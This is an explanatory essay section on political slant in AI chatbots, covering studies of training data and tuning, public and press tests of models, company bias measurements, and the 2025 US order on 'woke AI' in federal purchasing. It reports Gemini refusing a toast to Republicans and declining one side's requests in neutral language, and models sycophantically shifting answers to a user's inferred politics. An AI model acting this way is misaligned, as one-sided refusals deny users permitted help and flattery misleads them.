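Later researchers tried to separate the effects of initial training from those of tuning. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 89 political statements to 11 models in 30 ways, three times each, and collected 88,110 responses. Some versions reversed the politics of the statement, so that a model that agreed with everything would not count as biased. In all three families of open models, the base versions scored near zero, or neutral, and the tuned versions scored to the left. But the base results were shaky. One Llama base model came out moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion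 and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond".

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, examines documents sampled from the training data of three open models. The researchers used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the text used in the first stage of training, and 6.3 and 4.5 to one in the two datasets used to tune OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data.

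They also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, each presented 2,160 times in varied wordings. Across eight broad issues, such as welfare and migration, the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions. The model's positions closely tracked the balance of opinion in its training data, with a correlation of about 0.91 before tuning and 0.96 after the first stage of tuning (1 would be perfect).

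This is the strongest evidence on where the slant begins, and it suggests that the first stage of training sets the direction and tuning reinforces it. But each correlation rests on only eight issues. Ceron and colleagues could compare training stages in only one model, OLMo 3, and they didn't retrain a model on different data to see whether its politics changed. The models that classified the documents may also be slanted, although a separate count of news articles in the first-stage data, based on the outlets' known leanings, found a slant in the same direction.

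Only about 2.6 percent of the documents sampled from OLMo 3's first tuning dataset had a political lean, roughly 3,300 to the left and 500 to the right out of 145,000. Somebody who read 200 of them would find about five that leaned either way, too few to reveal much. If Gemini's data was similar, it could have acquired its slant without anyone at Google wanting one. But slanted data alone can't explain why Google released a chatbot that refused toasts to Republicans. Google must also have tested it poorly, which could have come from haste or from testers who all thought alike.

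Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that tuning can also make a model more balanced. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model from Meta. The base model took different sides on different subjects, writing that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model wrote neutral summaries of every political subject. Tam suspects that the left lean in earlier studies partly reflects their format, because a chatbot that must agree or disagree can't answer that there are good arguments on both sides.

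That's a serious objection to Rozado's tests, but it doesn't do much to defend Google. McArdle didn't restrict Gemini's answers, and it still praised one side and refused to praise the other. If Meta could tune a model to give balanced answers, Google's choices during tuning probably mattered too, whatever was in its training data.

Tuning also seems to teach attitudes to race and sex, which is relevant to Gemini's pictures. In one experiment described in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants but put applicants with disabilities at a disadvantage, while base models showed much weaker effects. This pattern resembles McArdle's complaint that "diversity" had come to include only some differences between people.

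Research on how models judge disputes between countries gives the cultural explanation some support. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described such disputes to seven pairs of base and tuned models and asked which of the two countries had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Tuning by the three Western companies moved their models away from China, and tuning by three of the four Chinese companies moved theirs towards it. Alibaba's Qwen changed the most, going from roughly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to 1.

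Seven pairs is a small sample, and chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also didn't test left against right. But their results suggest that the people who tune a model can pass on the outlook of their workplace, perhaps without meaning to. The cultural explanation of Gemini depends on something like that being true. Google hasn't released an untuned version of the Gemini that McArdle used, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for it.

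## Have chatbots become more balanced since, and should governments require it?

McArdle expected Google to remove the slant, whatever its cause. She told the Technology Policy Institute in March 2024 that, for both political and commercial reasons, the company couldn't anger half the country to placate a small minority. When Wallsten remarked that nobody knew yet whether Google had fixed Gemini, McArdle said she thought it would.

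McArdle expected much less from politicians. Some Republicans wanted a commission or a law to stop AI from being biased against conservatives. She thought this would fail even by their own standards, because such a regulator would need many competent conservative officials, but the civil service leaned left and the right hadn't built up people to staff it. She had raised this with a few Republican staffers and felt they had no good answer. She also thought it self-defeating to put America's most productive industry under a bureaucracy that kept it "afraid all the time". Wallsten added that people often propose a new agency because they can't define the problem, and McArdle agreed that this was usually true.

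The same lack of a definition makes it hard to say whether chatbots have become more balanced, because a chatbot can look neutral on one test and partisan on another.

### What the public sees

In a study released in May 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth and Stanford, let the public decide what counted as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, in pairs and without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Participants assessed how the answers leaned 180,126 times, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). For example, one model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, but didn't mention deterrence or the victims' families,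 and participants saw the answer as left-leaning.

On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw a left lean in nearly every model. Democrats saw it too, though less strongly than Republicans. Google's models were rated the least slanted, and their average rating didn't differ significantly from neutral. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times Google's, followed by those from Musk's company xAI.

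About 15 months after the scandal, the public rated Google's models as the most neutral in the industry. No comparable survey exists for the Gemini that McArdle used, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The survey also asked about policy, so it wouldn't have detected a refusal to toast Brian Kemp.

The researchers found that a short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted and, to many participants, better. If an instruction can reduce perceived slant, technical difficulty doesn't explain why other companies' models still leaned left. Hall acknowledged that people may see a plain fact as biased or a false claim as neutral. This problem matters less for questions like the one about the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which values should prevail.

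### The Post's 30-word answers

A year later The Washington Post put the study's questions to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Schaul (2026) explained in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that each model had to answer in at most 30 words, in language a 14-year-old could follow. A reporter marked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Unlike McArdle, who did not repeat her tests, the Post asked every question five times, and it found that the proportions of each kind of answer stayed fairly stable.

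OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers, and the model from China's DeepSeek did so about as often as OpenAI's. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers.

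Even the chatbots marketed as alternatives to liberal ones leaned left. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more answers that were wholly left-leaning. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on conservative principles, but Arya made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

OpenAI, which has a content partnership with the Post, said it could not replicate the findings. Google said the same of Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context.

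Anthropic had a point that the test gave chatbots little room to answer. A critic repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude. Using the Post's exact instructions, the critic got much the same results, which counts against OpenAI's reply. But without the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 percent, and without any of the Post's instructions it fell to 34 percent.

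Some of the questions were also poor tests of partisan lean. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted a yes as right-leaning, although most Republicans would probably say no. The critic kept only the questions where at least 30 percent of each party's supporters backed the answer assigned to their side. On those, GPT-5.5's share fell to 16 percent and Claude's to zero.

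However, a model can list both sides and still favour one. When the critic checked for this, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30 percent of Claude's. These figures are rough because newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did most of the grading. The Post's 80 percent therefore mainly describes very short answers, which do still show which argument a model leaves out when space is short. Longer answers also seem to lean left, but less strongly.

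### One chatbot, several results

For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025. The Pew Research Center's quiz put Arya in its most conservative category, the reverse of Arya's result in the Post's test. Gab may have changed the model in between, or its tuning may have taught Arya to pick conservative options from a list without carrying over to the arguments it wrote. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since Rozado's tests, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The other mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left.

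Gemini refused to take either quiz, replying that as an AI it had no political beliefs. That's a sensible answer to a question about its own opinions, but it also means that some of Gemini's neutrality comes from not answering, as Wallsten had noticed in March 2024.

Chatbots' political answers also depend on what the prompt says about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) covered 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on three tests, but their answers changed considerably when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican. Chatbots tend to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy, so a test that gives no hint of the user's politics measures only default answers that many users may not see.

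Newer models don't reliably score closer to the centre, either. According to one user who follows the Political Compass results, GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of the current models in 2026, while the much older GPT-4o was among the most moderate.

Gemini's tendency to give both sides has critics too. Many scholars argue that a middle position is still political and tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worried more about harm to vulnerable groups.

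On the question about conquering territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. This looks a lot like its 2024 answer about Stalin, which also presented two sides of a question that few people consider open. Somebody at Google has to decide which questions deserve two answers, and counting the arguments in a response can't determine that.

### How the companies measure balance

Google mostly states its aim in words. It says that on divisive topics, users probably want a balanced account of several points of view, unless they have asked for a particular one. Google set out rules for Gemini's behaviour in July 2024, five months after the scandal (Axios, *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot*, 2024). It still concedes in its current guidelines that Gemini's answers sometimes reflect "limited viewpoints".

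OpenAI has published a much more specific definition. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It penalises a chatbot for:

- dismissing the user's political view
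- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent. Angrily liberal questions made the models' answers more biased than angrily conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, a tenth of those could be biased without exceeding OpenAI's estimate. Brookings complained that the company had not given outsiders enough detail to repeat its test.

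Anthropic's method is close to an automated version of McArdle's. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, it sends a chatbot paired requests, such as one to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care and another to argue the opposite. A grading model then checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. The company also measures how often a chatbot acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. According to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

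Claude did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. A grader with that weakness might have rated the Gemini of February 2024 too highly, because it often declined one side's request in neutral-sounding language.

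Grok's 96 percent also shows the limits of the method, since a chatbot can argue well for whichever side a user names and still lean left when the user names neither, as Grok did in the Post's test. Anthropic itself says there is no agreed definition of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which made political balance a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name the model, but it is plainly Gemini. The order blames training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, a stronger claim than anything Google has admitted.

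Agencies may buy only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

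The order says the federal government should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to other customers. It therefore creates neither the commission nor the general law that McArdle argued against 16 months earlier.

The rules fit the Gemini affair loosely. They apply to language models, but the leading example concerns pictures. If Gemini's text answers leaned left by accident, as Brin believed, the ban on intentional slant would not have covered them, although the broader requirement that the tool be neutral might have.

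### From order to contract

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) mainly requires paperwork. A supplier must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests with paired political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules there too. The memo expires after two years unless his office extends it.

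Vought also left "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) out of the neutrality principle, which in the order had forbidden models to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares the result to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. The law firm Crowell's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo doesn't prohibit any particular model. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

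Agencies have since applied the memo in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) put it into effect department-wide in May. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the government, spent months on a standard contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to drafts of the clause, in part over the "unbiased AI principles".

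The final clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause drops most references to those principles and the ban on partisan judgements. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. If the government cancels for cause, the supplier's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25 percent of the affected order.

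But Will (2026) also noted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time.

The Pentagon kept the original language. On 20 October its head of contracting policy issued templates for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles" and said that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Pentagon departments can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

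The order has had little visible effect on the chatbots themselves. The public already rated Google's models as the most neutral two months before Trump signed it, so Google evidently didn't need it. OpenAI's model still leaned left in the Post's test, three months after the deadline for agencies. Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, according to eWeek, although The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats the company's work on balance as a response to political demands in the United States.

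### Should the government be asking?

Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped officials define "woke AI" for the order, defended it in City Journal. He argued that every company builds some set of values into its chatbot, openly or not, and that the federal government needn't buy chatbots with values it considers harmful. The government is often the biggest customer of large technology firms, so he expected its terms to influence the whole industry.

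Rufo is right that no chatbot is free of values, but that includes any chatbot that meets the government's standard, so neutrality is harder to demand than he admits. He also assumes that companies choose these values, while the research on training data suggests that a slant can develop without anyone choosing it.

Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025) opposes the order as a threat to free speech. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Meta. The paper argues that "ideological bias" is so vague that developers must guess what will satisfy officials, and that guessing wrong would hurt small firms most. Its best example is from Missouri, where the attorney general wrote to four technology companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. He wasn't enforcing the order, but his letters show how easily an official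 can treat an unwelcome judgement as a factual error.

The free-speech objection seems weak against the order as written, because any buyer can specify what it wants and the companies can still sell other models to the public. The objection becomes stronger if companies change their public chatbots to keep federal contracts, as Rufo predicts.

Vagueness is the more serious problem. Hall, whose study offers one way to measure slant, pointed out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to measure ideological bias or avoid sliding into censorship. The October 2026 clause lets the government test for bias without defining a passing result, so a later administration could use the same words to look for a different ideology.
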